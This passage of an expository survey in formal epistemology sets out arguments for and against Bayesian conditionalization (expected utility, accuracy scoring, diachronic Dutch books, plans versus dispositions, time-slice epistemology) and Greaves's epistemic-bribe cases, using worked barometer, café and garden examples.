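| Take the umbrella | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Leave it | 1.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

An agent that doesn't look has to choose one row, while an agent that looks can take the larger number in each column, 2.0 and 5.6, and so gains 0.6. Choosing the best act for each reading is never worth less than choosing one act for all of them, and it is worth more unless a single act is best after every reading.

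Good compared looking at the evidence with not looking. Peter M. Brown, in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* (1976), assumed that the evidence would arrive and compared ways of responding to it. An agent that conditionalizes will choose the act with the larger number in each column, because that act maximizes expected utility by its new credences. So the agent, judging by its prior, can't expect any other rule to lead to better decisions.

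In *Bayesian epistemology III*, Pettigrew (2012) sets out the proofs of Brown's theorem and of Greaves and Wallace's side by side, and they are almost the same. They differ in what makes the agent's option the best one. In Brown's proof, the agent selects an act by maximizing expected utility, so that act is best by definition. The new credence in Greaves and Wallace's proof is not selected that way. As *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) points out, replacing utility with accuracy in Brown's proof is not quite enough. The proof also needs strict propriety to establish that the new credence is best.

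Brown's result is also weaker, because it allows ties. In the umbrella problem, conditionalizing and jumping both earn 7.6. So does every rule that puts the credence in rain above 0.5 after "low" and below 0.5 after "high". One decision cannot single out a rule, because the agent's choice depends only on which side of a threshold their credence is on.

Rules that tie in the first decision can differ in a second. Suppose the agent is also deciding whether to cancel a day trip. Cancelling loses 8 units of utility if the day turns out dry, and going loses 2 if it rains, so the agent should cancel only if its credence in rain is above 0.8. An agent that conditionalizes always goes on the trip and has an expected loss of 0.6. An agent that jumps cancels after "low" and has an expected loss of 1.24. Ignoring the barometer also gives an expected loss of 0.6, so it ties with conditionalizing here,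 though not in the umbrella decision. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, states the general fact that for every rule that departs from conditionalization, there is at least one decision in which the agent expects to do worse with that rule.

### From decisions back to accuracy

Levinstein uses this fact to explain where accuracy scores come from. He describes any choice between two options by its threshold q and its stakes W. The loss is q × W if you act as if it will rain and it stays dry, and (1 − q) × W if you act as if it will stay dry and it rains. The umbrella decision has a threshold of 0.5 and stakes of 12, and the trip has a threshold of 0.8 and stakes of 10.

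An agent often doesn't know which decisions it will face. Suppose it thinks that every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, with stakes of 1. If it rains, an agent with credence x goes wrong in every decision whose threshold is above x, and each mistake costs 1 − q. If it stays dry, the agent goes wrong whenever the threshold is below x, and each mistake costs q. Averaging over thresholds gives

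$$\int_x^1 (1-q)\,dq = \frac{(1-x)^2}{2} \quad\text{if it rains, and}\quad \int_0^x q\,dq = \frac{x^2}{2} \quad\text{if it stays dry.}$$

These are half the squared distances given at the start of this section. For an agent with these expectations, inaccuracy measured by the Brier score is equivalent to utility lost through bad decisions. Its expected loss is about 0.071 if it conditionalizes, 0.10 if it jumps and 0.105 if it ignores the barometer.

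An agent with different expectations will use a different score. If it attaches most importance to thresholds near 0 and 1, for example, it will use something like the log score. Levinstein relies on a 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish. If the agent gives some weight to almost every threshold, the result is a strictly proper score. If it gives no weight to a range of thresholds, the score is still proper but allows ties within that range.

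This gives a reason for strict propriety that someone who doesn't value accuracy for its own sake can accept. But the strength of that reason depends on which decisions an agent expects to face. An agent that was sure it would only ever face umbrella decisions would have no practical reason to prefer 0.632 to 1. Levinstein notes that the difference between credences of 0.01 and 0.0001 in a house fire matters when buying insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters. For real agents, then, some departures from conditionalization make almost no practical difference.

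Greaves and Wallace wanted a justification based on epistemically good outcomes, and philosophers who share that aim may not want one that depends on practical choices, such as whether to bet or carry an umbrella. Levinstein doesn't claim to have shown that a purely epistemic defence is impossible. His derivation assumes that the agent's credences don't affect the events they concern.

### A sure loss for other rules

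A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together guarantee it a loss. In a *diachronic* Dutch book, the agent makes some of the bets before the evidence arrives and some afterwards. Lewis wrote the diachronic Dutch book argument in a 1972 course handout, and Paul Teller published it with his permission. Lewis's own version appeared much later as *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis, 1999).

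Suppose the agent that ignores the barometer values money in proportion to the amount and will buy or sell any bet at the price it considers fair. On the stairs, a bookmaker sells it two tickets. One pays £38 if the barometer reads "low" and it rains, and its fair price is 0.24 × £38 = £9.12. The other pays £24 if the barometer reads "high", and its fair price is 0.62 × £24 = £14.88. The two tickets cost £24 in total. If the barometer reads "high", the agent gets its £24 back. If it reads "low", the agent has paid £24 for a ticket that pays £38 if it rains. Together, the tickets form a *conditional bet*, a bet on rain that is cancelled unless the barometer reads "low".

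If the reading is "low", the bookmaker offers to buy from the agent a bet that pays £38 if it rains. The agent's credence in rain is still 0.3, so it considers £11.40 a fair price and sells, although it bought the same bet for £24. The agent also loses money if the reading is "high", because on the stairs it paid £3.80 for a ticket worth £10 only if the barometer reads "low".

| | "Low" and rain | "Low" and dry | "High" |
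|---|---|---|---|
| Two tickets bought for £24 | +£14.00 | −£24.00 | £0 |
| Bet on rain sold for £11.40 | −£26.60 | +£11.40 | not offered |
| Side bet on "low" | +£6.20 | +£6.20 | −£3.80 |
| Total | −£6.40 | −£6.40 | −£3.80 |

Against an agent that jumps, the bookmaker reverses the main bets. He buys the conditional bet from the agent for £24, then sells it back for £38 once the agent is certain of rain. An agent that conditionalizes would buy and sell at the same price, £24, and the bookmaker could not make a certain profit. He can exploit the other agents without knowing anything about the weather, but he must know in advance which rule an agent will follow to choose which side of the bets to take.

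The money mainly serves to reveal a conflict in the agent's valuations. Lewis observed that the conditional bet has the same outcomes as a plan to wait for the reading and bet on rain only if the reading is "low". The agent that ignores the barometer gives this bet two different prices, one based on its credences on the stairs and the other on its plan for the hall.

McNamara and Zhang, in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, question whether the plan and the conditional bet are always equivalent. They consider a fair die and the sentence "If the die landed on 1, 2 or 3, it landed on 2". Most people would give this sentence a credence of 1/3, then raise it to 1 after learning that the die landed on an even number. Conditionalization would allow at most 2/3. McNamara and Zhang argue that this change need not expose anyone to a sure loss, because the equivalence can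 fail for bets on sentences that contain "if". For plain factual claims, such as those about rain and barometers, their more general rule agrees with conditionalization.

Another gap concerns rules that permit more than one response to the same evidence. The update rules discussed so far return exactly one set of credences for each piece of evidence, an assumption Pettigrew calls Deterministic Updating. He imagines a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. Her credences are 0.6 for Panama City and 0.2 for Pensacola, both in Florida, 0.15 for Mobile and 0.05 for Biloxi. If she learns that it hit Florida, conditionalization requires credences of 0.75 in Panama City and 0.25 in Pensacola. Suppose she instead follows a rule that permits either 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.8 and 0.2, and that permits the same two options for Mobile and Biloxi if she learns that it hit one of them.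 No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her, because her prior is a weighted average of the credences her rule permits.

The arguments from expected utility and expected accuracy can still count against the looser rule. If we score the rule by averaging the results of its permitted responses, conditionalization has a higher expected score given her prior. But we could also treat the response she ends up with as a further fact about which she might have had prior credences. With some such credences, her response would in effect be evidence of where the hurricane hit, and her rule would be as good as any other. Pettigrew thinks the first method is reasonable but knows of no argument that rules out the second. If he is right, the case for conditionalization is much stronger against other single-response rules than against permissive ones.

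### An argument that does not rely on the prior

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, combine the accuracy approach with an idea from Dutch book arguments. They score an agent's prior and later credences together. If the agent's rule is not conditionalization, some other combination of prior and rule has a better total score in every possible state of the world.

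The agent that ignores the barometer is again an example. We can score its credences in the four combinations of weather and reading by their squared distance from the truth, once on the stairs and once in the hall, and add the results. A second agent has a prior of 0.17 for rain with "low", 0.13 for rain with "high", 0.17 for dry weather with "low" and 0.53 for dry weather with "high". It moves to a credence in rain of 0.35 after "low" and 0.25 after "high". Its total loss is about 0.034 lower than the first agent's whichever of the four combinations is actual. The second agent doesn't conditionalize either, since that would take it to 0.5 after "low", so some other prior and way of updating would together have a lower loss than the second agent's in every case.

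This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's credences, because the second agent does better whatever happens. The argument therefore applies to the combination of prior and rule, and the first agent could respond by changing either one. An agent determined to ignore the barometer could adopt a prior on which the reading is independent of the weather.

### Trusting the prior, the list and the independence of the evidence

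The other accuracy argument and Brown's theorem rank rules by their expected performance under the agent's own prior, which can differ from their actual performance, so they are of little help to an agent whose prior is badly wrong. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and someone has wired the barometer backwards, so that it reads "low" on 80% of dry days and 20% of wet ones. An agent that conditionalizes on its mistaken prior will have an average loss of about 0.43, about twice the 0.21 it would get by ignoring the instrument. On the stairs, it would still have expected a loss of 0.143.

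The agent also needs to know what evidence it might receive. Pettigrew separates this into three assumptions: the agent learns some proposition with certainty, the propositions it might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and it had a prior opinion about each of them. All three hold when the agent is about to read an unambiguous barometer. The first fails if the agent only glances at the barometer in a dim hall and is left 80% confident of the reading.

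The second assumption can fail in less obvious ways. Suppose the agent stays upstairs and relies on a housemate to call out the barometer reading. He pays more attention to the barometer when the sky is dark, so he always calls out a "low" reading when it is going to rain, but only half the time when the day will be dry. He never calls out a "high" one. If the agent hears him and conditionalizes on "the needle is at low", its credence in rain is 0.632. But the prior probability that he calls out and it rains is 0.24, while the probability that he calls out and it stays dry is only 0.07, half the 0.14 probability of a low reading on a dry day. By the agent's prior, the credence with the lowest expected loss after a call is therefore 0.24 divided by 0.31, or 0.774. The agent would reach this credence by conditionalizing on the fact that he called out, which contains more information than the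 reading itself.

The natural reply is that the agent did learn that he called out, and should have used everything it learned. This reply works whenever an agent can tell what its evidence is. Schoenfield (2017) examines Greaves and Wallace's argument with the general case in mind. Some philosophers, whom Gallow calls externalists in *Updating for Externalists*, hold that an agent cannot always tell from its evidence what that evidence is. Gallow cites a result by Bernhard Salow that an externalist who conditionalizes could design experiments guaranteed to raise their own credence in a claim of their choosing. The usual justification does not cover such agents, and Gallow looks for a different rule for them.

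Finally, the comparison on the stairs uses the same four cells for every rule, so it assumes that the agent's choice of rule affects neither the weather nor the reading. A prankster who finds out which rule the agent has chosen could make that assumption false. If the rule is to go to 0.632 on "low" and 0.097 on "high", he replaces the needle with one that points to either word at random. If the rule is to ignore the reading, he leaves the barometer alone. The first rule now has an expected loss of 0.286, while ignoring the barometer still has 0.21. The proof fails at its first step, because the agent can no longer multiply the losses for every rule by the same prior credences. It also fails when a credence changes the fact it is about, as when a patient's confidence in recovering helps them to recover.

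## Does a rule chosen in advance govern the agent once the evidence arrives?

On the stairs, conditionalizing is the agent's best rule according to its prior. When the agent walks into the hall and sees "low", its credence in rain is still 0.3, and something has to raise it to 0.632. If nothing does, the agent stays at 0.3 despite having planned to conditionalize. Philosophers disagree about whether this agent is irrational and, if so, why.

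### Three versions of conditionalization

Pettigrew distinguishes three norms called conditionalization. *Actual conditionalization*, his name for the act version, concerns the credences an agent actually has before and after the evidence arrives. *Plan conditionalization* concerns the plan the agent endorses beforehand. *Dispositional conditionalization* applies the same requirement to how the agent is disposed to respond, whether or not it has made a plan.

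The betting and accuracy arguments for conditionalization all assess rules, so they apply most directly to plans and dispositions. To reach the credence in the hall, they need help. Pettigrew describes three ways to provide it:

- We can assume that the agent always knows which exclusive pieces of evidence it might receive, that it must plan a response to each, and that it must then follow through. Philosophers have denied each of these claims, and Pettigrew himself denied the last in a 2016 book.
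- We can assume that the agent has dispositions. If it stays at 0.3 after "low", it must have been disposed to do so, and that disposition was faulty.
- We can require the agent to update as some permissible plan or disposition would have made it update, even if it had neither.

All three depend on Deterministic Updating, the assumption that a rule gives exactly one response to each piece of evidence. Suppose the agent stays at 0.3 after "low" and explains that its plan permitted either 0.3 or 0.9. Like the meteorologist's rule, this plan is safe from bookmakers, because the agent's prior is a weighted average of the credences the plan permits. Pettigrew shows that almost any later credences belong to some plan that is safe in this way, as long as they assign probability 1 to the evidence. Without Deterministic Updating, the Dutch book argument shows little more than that the agent in the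 hall should be certain the needle is at "low".

### A bad plan but a good disposition

Pettigrew treats plans and dispositions much alike in his arguments. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring* that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good disposition.

Horowitz starts with the usual way of judging a plan, which is to ask how well things will go if the planner carries it out. Giving half of one's London Marathon prize money to charity is a better plan than throwing it all down a drain, even for someone with no chance of winning. When the plan is about what to believe, she takes "going well" to mean ending up with accurate beliefs.

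In her main example, she is choosing a pet for her son from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. You learn that she chose a salamander. If nothing else you know favours either salamander, conditionalization gives you a credence of 0.5 that the pet is red, which seems right. This answers the question of how likely the pet is to be red, given that it is a salamander. But a planner knows more than that about the circumstances in which she will carry out her plan.

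She knows she will have *learned* that the pet is a salamander, which is a different fact from the pet being a salamander. The difference matters if she is more likely to learn it in some cases than in others, as with the housemate who called out some "low" readings but not others.

The planner also knows that they will hold the belief the plan prescribes. Horowitz changes the story so that the buyer wants you to be right and can match her choice to your belief. If you believe the pet is red, she buys the red salamander, and if you are neutral, she flips a coin. By the Brier score, a plan to adopt a credence of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 however the coin lands, while a plan to be certain of red has no loss. Certainty is the better plan, although nothing you have learned favours red over spotted. Horowitz thinks 0.5 is still the rational response, so she concludes that something is wrong with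 judging that response as a plan.

If the planner plans to respond rationally, she can assume that her response will be rational. She should then plan to ignore any evidence that her response is a mistake, because she is only considering cases in which it isn't.

Another option is to judge a plan by what happens when someone *tries* to carry it out, as Schoenfield suggested in 2015. Someone who is always late may do best by planning to leave earlier than they need to. In a standard example, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Paris, then notices that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to affect her reasoning. Her calculation is correct, so conditionalizing properly would make her confident that she has enough fuel. But she may make a mistake if she tries to conditionalize, so she may do better with a simple plan to suspend judgement about any calculation made at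 that height. Horowitz points out that judging plans this way takes us even further from conditionalization.

Horowitz thinks dispositions are different because we usually judge them from the outside. She imagines Connie and Donnie, who both think that the pet is very likely to be green if it is a lizard. On learning that it is a lizard, Connie is disposed to become confident that it is green, and Donnie that it is blue. Donnie's disposition therefore leads him to a belief that is likely to be inaccurate, given what he thought before. Super-Connie is disposed to use all the extra information available to a planner, so her beliefs will be more accurate than Connie's. Horowitz still defends Connie's disposition, because we expect people to respond to what they have learned, and not to everything else that is true at the time.

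Horowitz's cases show that conditionalization isn't always the best plan, but it often is. The agent with the barometer learns "low" exactly when the needle is at "low", its credence doesn't affect the weather, and it has no reason to doubt its own reasoning, so the planner's extra information makes no difference. Her defence of the disposition also depends on letting the theorist decide what a good disposition is for, and she says she hasn't worked out the details. Someone who prefers plans could ask for the same freedom and judge a plan only by what the agent will have learned.

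If Horowitz is right, conditionalization is more like a specification for machinery than advice an agent would always give itself. A disposition produces a new credence without the agent having to select that credence, and we can assess the disposition as an engineer assesses a state estimator. But an agent able to choose its own dispositions might prefer Super-Connie's. Horowitz accepts this consequence and says it should worry anyone who thinks rational agents must be able to endorse in advance the way they update.

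### Planning to believe the truth

*Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell 2022) also distinguishes between following a rule and planning to follow it. The most accurate rule is the *truth rule*, which assigns 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. If the agent with the barometer could follow this rule, its expected loss would be zero. But if it only plans to follow the rule, it has to guess the weather from the needle. It then becomes certain of its guess after either reading, which gives it a higher expected loss than conditionalizing would.

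This agent can tell which reading it has seen, but Isaacs and Russell also consider someone who can't tell what evidence they have. You are waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be your friend or a stranger who looks similar. If it is your friend, you always recognize them. If it is a stranger, you can't tell, and half the time you respond as if you had recognized your friend. Introspection doesn't help, because you are just as bad at telling apart how the two cases feel.

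It seems natural to plan to be certain when you see your friend and to stay at 0.5 when you see a stranger, since a stranger's arrival gives you no evidence either way. The table compares this plan with three others, giving the expected Brier loss for each if you could follow it perfectly and if you plan to follow it but make your usual mistakes.

| Planned credence that it is your friend | Loss if followed | Loss if planned |
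|---|---|---|
| 1 for friend, 0 for stranger (truth rule) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 for friend, 0.5 for stranger | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for both | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 for friend, 0 for stranger | 0.056 | 0.167 |

The natural plan does worse than planning to learn nothing. A quarter of the time, it makes you certain that a stranger is your friend, for a loss of 1. Another quarter of the time, it leaves you with a credence of 0.5 that a stranger is your friend, for a loss of 0.25. Its average loss is 0.313. The last plan is the best one available. You respond as if you had seen your friend in three quarters of cases, and in two thirds of those you really have, so 2/3 is the best credence to adopt. You respond as if you had seen a stranger only when you have, so adopting a credence of 0 then incurs no loss.

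This plan isn't conditionalization on who came in, because seeing your friend moves you from 0.5 to 2/3 without making you certain of anything new. But mistakes don't always rule out conditionalization. Suppose you look at an unmarked clock whose pointer has twelve positions, and your guess about its position is equally likely to be right, one place too early or one place too late. The best plan for each position is then to conditionalize on the pointer being within one place of it, although you will often follow the plan for the wrong position. Isaacs and Russell work out when conditionalizing on a given set of exclusive facts is the best plan in cases of this kind. The agent must never confuse cases in which different facts hold, and all cases in which the same fact holds must lead to the same mix of guesses.

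Isaacs and Russell compare the problem to designing a robot from a limited stock of parts. They ask which plan would lead to the most accurate credences, given how the agent actually behaves when it tries to follow each one. They do not assume that evidence determines which plans an agent can have. On this view, a plan is a way of setting the machinery, and its merit depends on what the machinery then does.

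### When must an agent keep to its plan?

Knowing the best plan for the café doesn't settle what you should believe once a stranger has walked in. Many externalists would say that when you see your friend, you learn that it is your friend, but when you see a stranger, you learn only that someone who looks like your friend has come in. This weaker evidence, E, is *opaque*, meaning that it doesn't settle what your evidence is, because E is true in both cases. Conditionalizing on E leaves your credence that it is your friend at 0.5. But conditionalizing on E being *all* you had learned would lower it to 0, because you would have learned more from seeing your friend. Schoenfield and Matthias Hild showed that when evidence can be opaque, the usual arguments support this second response.

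Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, replies that these arguments, like the original ones, show only which plan is best beforehand. They need a further premise, a principle of *plan coherence*, to show that the agent is required to carry out that plan. The principle can't apply to every plan, because the best plan of all is to believe whatever is true, and nobody is irrational for failing to do that.

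His own principle is that an agent must carry out its best plan for a condition when that condition is exactly what it has learned. In his example, a poker player's best plan is to raise if she has the best hand. She does have it, but she can't see the other players' cards, and their behaviour suggests that she doesn't, so she isn't required to raise. Similarly, you have learned E but not "E is all I have learned", so you aren't required to carry out your plan for the latter. Your best plan for E is to stay at 0.5.

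An agent can also be released from its plan if it learns more than that the plan's condition has been met. For example, someone who planned to sell a lottery ticket if offered $100 can reconsider if they learn both that the offer has been made and that the ticket has won.

This principle lets Zendejas Medina argue for conditionalization without treating credences as options. Suppose the agent on the stairs can plan to buy a ticket that costs 30p and pays £1 if it rains. Before seeing the reading, it expects to gain about 33p by buying if the reading is "low", so it strictly prefers the plan "buy if low" to the plan "don't buy if low". If it then sees "low" but keeps its credence in rain at 0.3, it is indifferent between buying and not buying. It has learned only that the plan's condition holds, which doesn't explain the change in preference. The agent compares only ordinary acts, so this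 argument works even if updating is part of the machinery that selects actions.

A rule chosen in advance governs the agent after the evidence arrives only if the agent is obliged to keep to their plans. Zendejas Medina admits that he has no argument against someone who rejects every such obligation, but he offers an example. Yesterday a man thought a raincoat was better than an umbrella if it rained. This morning he took the umbrella, and he explains that he changed his mind when he learned it was raining. That is a strange explanation, because his plan was already about what to do in the rain.

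Rooyakkers (2024), in *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, is less convinced. He asks why breaking a plan should be irrational even if there is a reason to keep to it, and whether that reason has anything to do with accuracy. Someone tired of replanning has a practical reason to stick with the old plan, but that doesn't make the beliefs formed by following it more accurate.

### Time-slice epistemology

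Some philosophers deny that past plans and past credences bind an agent. Sarah Moss set out this view in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015). According to *time-slice epistemology*, what it is rational for you to believe or do at a time depends only on your mental states at that time, and all other facts about rationality follow from facts of this kind. A plan you made yesterday can therefore matter now only through your present mental states, such as still holding the plan or remembering it.

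Brian Hedden defended a similar view in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), partly by considering puzzles about personal identity. If a person split into two, we might not know whether either one was the original person, but it seems we wouldn't need to know this to say what each should believe. Hedden therefore thinks that a person's past beliefs bear on their present ones in the same way as other people's beliefs do. On this view, a sure loss from bets made at different times is like a loss that two people's bets jointly produce, which need not show that either person is irrational.

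Hedden replaces conditionalization with the norm that your credences at any time should be those that your total evidence at that time supports. He holds that the evidence supports only one set of credences. In the hall, the agent knows that it rains on 30% of days, that the barometer is right 80% of the time, and that the needle is at "low". Together, these facts support a credence of 0.632 in rain, whatever the agent believed on the stairs.

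The claim that evidence supports only one set of credences is controversial, and Hedden's norm would be much weaker without it. If the same evidence permitted a credence of either 0.4 or 0.7, an agent could switch between them every hour without being irrational at any moment. Many people would find that unreasonable, and actual conditionalization forbids it.

### A direct argument for actual updating

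Rooyakkers quotes a doubt from Pettigrew's 2016 book that is close to the time-slice view. An agent that has just received evidence knows that its old credences are defective, so nothing compels it to keep trusting them. Most arguments for actual updating use the old credences to judge the new ones. Rooyakkers looks for an argument that avoids this and doesn't mention plans.

Rooyakkers scores the agent's earlier and later credences together, as Pettigrew and Briggs do for a prior and a rule. But he counts the later credences only in cases where the evidence is true, an idea he takes from Gallow. Once the agent has learned "low", it no longer matters how accurate its later credences would have been if the needle had been at "high". Rooyakkers then argues that if the two sets of credences don't fit actual conditionalization, some alternative is more accurate in every case.

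For example, the agent that stays at 0.3 after "low" does worse in all four cases than a second agent. The second agent starts with credences of 0.18 in rain with "low", 0.18 in dry weather with "low", 0.07 in rain with "high" and 0.57 in dry weather with "high", then moves to 0.35 in rain after "low". Its loss is lower by at least 0.014 in each case if we add up the squared distances from the truth and ignore the later credences when the needle is at "high".

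This depends on adding the two scores together, but not on any agent's estimate of what is likely. A time-slice theorist can object that the agent in the hall can't change what it believed on the stairs, so a low score for the pair doesn't make its present credence irrational. Rooyakkers's premises also apply when an agent loses evidence. If it forgets the reading, it should adopt credences that would return it to 0.632 if it learned "low" again. He sets aside cases like the café, where the agent may not know what it has learned.

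### What is irrational in each case?

Four example agents show where these views differ. All of them know how often it rains and how reliable the barometer is, and all of them see it read "low". Two start with a credence of 0.3 in rain, which their evidence supports. The other two start at 0.6 for no good reason, and conditionalizing would take them to 0.857. The table shows the criticisms that follow from each view, either of the change in credence or of the credence the agent holds in the hall.

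| Agent | Plan coherence | Disposition | Actual updating | Time-slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.3, plans 0.632, stays at 0.3 | The broken plan | The disposition | The pair of credences | The later credence |
| Starts at 0.3, plans to stay there, moves to 0.632 | The plan | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Starts at 0.6, plans 0.857, moves to 0.857 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The later credence |
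| Starts at 0.6, plans 0.857, moves to 0.632 | The broken plan | The disposition | The pair of credences | Nothing |

The disposition column assumes that each agent's response is typical of it. A single failure could also come from a good disposition that misfired, as when a reliable estimator gives one wrong output. The views disagree most about the last agent. It reached the credence its evidence supports by abandoning an unreasonable starting point that it had no new reason to doubt. A time-slice theorist would not fault its current credence, but on the other three views there is something wrong with how the agent reached it.

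## Should an agent accept one false belief to make its other beliefs more accurate?

The umbrella-carrier's credence in rain has no effect on the weather, and the accuracy arguments for conditionalization rely on this kind of independence. But if adopting a credence is an act, its consequences may include changes to the facts the agent has beliefs about. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves described an agent who can make most of her beliefs more accurate by denying something she can plainly see.

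### Alice, Bob and Emily

Two of Greaves's cases involve a single proposition. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is also x.

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, calculate the expected squared distance between a credence x and the truth in each case. For Alice it is (1 − x)³ + x³, which is smallest at 0.5. For Bob it is x(1 − x), which is zero at both 0 and 1. If they choose their credences for accuracy alone, Alice should choose 0.5, and Bob should become certain either that he will succeed or that he will fail.

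In the third case, Emily is walking through a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and may come out in a minute. They can read Emily's mind, and if her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of them has a chance of 1 − 0.5x of coming out. That chance is 0.5 if Emily is certain that the child is there, but if she becomes certain that there is no child, all ten will come out.

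Emily knows all this, so once she has settled on x, her best credence for each of the ten is its chance, 1 − 0.5x. The visible child really is there, so her credence about that child has a loss of (1 − x)². Her credence about each of the others has an expected loss of 0.5x(1 − 0.5x). Her total expected loss is

$$(1-x)^2 + 10 \times 0.5x\,(1-0.5x) = 1 + 3x - 1.5x^2.$$

If she believes that the child is there, her total inaccuracy is 2.5, all from her uncertainty about the summerhouse, whereas if she denies it, the total is 1, all from that one false belief. The total rises steadily as x, her degree of belief that the child is there, goes from 0 to 1, so complete denial gives the lowest total. Philosophers call this kind of offer an *epistemic bribe*.

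How much the false belief improves Emily's other beliefs depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With four, her total inaccuracy is 1 whatever she believes, and with three she does best to believe what she sees.

The result also depends on the measure of accuracy. The log score gives an infinite loss for a credence of 0 in a truth, so by that measure the worst thing Emily could do is completely deny that the child she sees is there. But a credence of about 0.06 that the child is there still does better than a credence of 1, with an expected loss of about 4.2 compared with 6.9.

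Suppose we go back to squared distance but count the visible child three times as heavily as each of the others. Denial then has a loss of 3 and honesty 2.5, so Emily should believe the child is there. But if we put thirteen children in the summerhouse, honesty has a loss of 3.25 and denial again has the lower loss. Konek and Levinstein point out that, for any measure of accuracy, there is a case in which taking the bribe gives the most accurate beliefs, so choosing a different measure doesn't solve the problem.

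### Evidential and causal versions

Decision theorists know that Savage's theory goes wrong when acts affect states. Konek and Levinstein give the example of someone deciding whether to turn on the oven. Whether this person eats well or goes hungry, leaving the oven off saves gas. If we treat "eats well" and "goes hungry" as states with fixed probabilities, leaving the oven off always comes out better, so it would never be rational to cook.

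There are two standard ways to fix this. *Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome by the agent's credence in it given that she performs the act. *Causal decision theory* weights each outcome by how likely it would be if she were to perform the act. We can apply either theory to adopting a new set of credences q. Let c be the agent's current credences and I(q, w) the inaccuracy of q in world w. A single bar means "given that" and a double bar means "if she were to".

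| Version | Expected inaccuracy of q |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights (Savage) | Σ c(w) × I(q, w) |
| Evidential | Σ c(w \| adopt q) × I(q, w) |
| Causal | Σ c(w ‖ adopt q) × I(q, w) |

Emily's credence affects what the children do, so it is also evidence of what they will do. Both the evidential and the causal versions therefore give an inaccuracy of 1 for denial and 2.5 for honesty, so on both Emily should accept the false belief. The two versions also agree about Alice and Bob.

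The evidential and causal versions would disagree if Emily's credence indicated whether the children would come out but didn't affect whether they did. For example, nobody might read her mind, but a scent in the garden might make some visitors doubt what they see and also draw the children outside. Denial could still look attractive on the evidential version, because it would be a sign that the children were coming. On the causal version, Emily should believe what she sees, since doubting it would not bring the children out.

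Greaves thinks that most people feel torn about the original case, but that we would not ordinarily call Emily rational if she ignored conclusive evidence of a child in front of her. The fixed-weight version avoids the bribe, but Greaves objects that its verdicts depend on how we divide the possibilities into states. Konek and Levinstein reply that the finest division is the right one, because only its states determine whether each proposition the agent has a credence in is true.

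Greaves's deeper worry is about *consequentialism*, the view that the right option is whichever has the best results. Any reasonable measure of overall accuracy adds up an agent's successes and failures across all her beliefs, so consequentialism about accuracy permits her to make one belief less accurate to improve many others. Our ordinary notion of epistemic rationality does not seem to permit this, and Greaves concludes that the notion doesn't fit consequentialism, at least when accuracy is the only good. If she is right, anyone who treats updating as an act and judges it by the accuracy it produces has to accept such trades or stop claiming to describe rational belief.

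### Acts and states

Konek and Levinstein defend consequentialism by distinguishing the act of adopting a set of credences from the state of having them. Emily could evaluate either one, but Konek and Levinstein think acts and states are good in different ways.

They explain the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake that he can't fix by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in her notes. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. We try to make the world fit our desires, and we try to make our beliefs fit the world.

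On this view, an act is good to the extent that it brings about what the agent wants, and a belief state is good to the extent that it is accurate. A belief can change the world, but that isn't what makes it a good belief. In Konek and Levinstein's example, God believes that there is light before there is any. Even if the belief causes light to appear, it has no epistemic value until there is light.

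They then use one rule for both, which is to prefer the option whose value you estimate to be higher. The value of an act A in a world w is the world's utility, u(w), multiplied by how much the act promotes that world. The value of a state q is its accuracy:

$$V_A(w) = \frac{c(w \,\|\, A)}{c(w)}\,u(w), \qquad V_q(w) = -I(q,w).$$

To estimate the value of an act or a state, the agent averages over worlds with weights c(w). In the formula for acts, c(w) cancels and leaves causal expected utility, but in the formula for states nothing cancels, which leaves the fixed-weight version. On this account, fixed weights are correct for evaluating states, even though they look like a mistake in a theory of action.

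Suppose Emily starts with a credence of 1 in the visible child and 0.5 in each of the ten others coming out. In the bribed state, she would have a credence of 0 in the visible child and 1 in each of the others. Judged by her current beliefs about the garden, the bribed state has an expected loss of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, while her present state has an expected loss of 2.5. But moving to the bribed state would bring all ten children out and leave her with a loss of 1. She can therefore prefer to make the move even though her current beliefs about the garden rate the bribed state as less accurate than her present one.

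If Emily takes the bribe, she will know that the most accurate state gives a credence of 1 to all eleven children. She can't gain by adopting that state, because each summerhouse child would then have only a 0.5 chance of coming out, and her expected loss would rise from 1 to 5. But she should still regard it as a better picture of the garden than her own. Konek and Levinstein consider an agent epistemically irrational if she prefers another state to her own or ought to prefer one given her evidence. So Emily's act can be best for accuracy even though it leaves her in an irrational state.

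This verdict needs an extra assumption. If Emily took the bribe, she would have a credence of 0 in the child being there, so she would calculate an expected loss of zero for her own state. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle called *Deference to Chance*, which requires an agent who knows the objective chances to estimate accuracy with them, even where her own credences differ. They admit that the principle isn't fully general, since someone could also bribe Emily to have false credences about the chances. Their case against the bribe depends partly on Emily's evidence, as well as on the value of accuracy.

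The table compares the acts and states that come out best for each of Greaves's agents.

| | Credence that is best to adopt | Credences that are rational to have |
|---|---|---|
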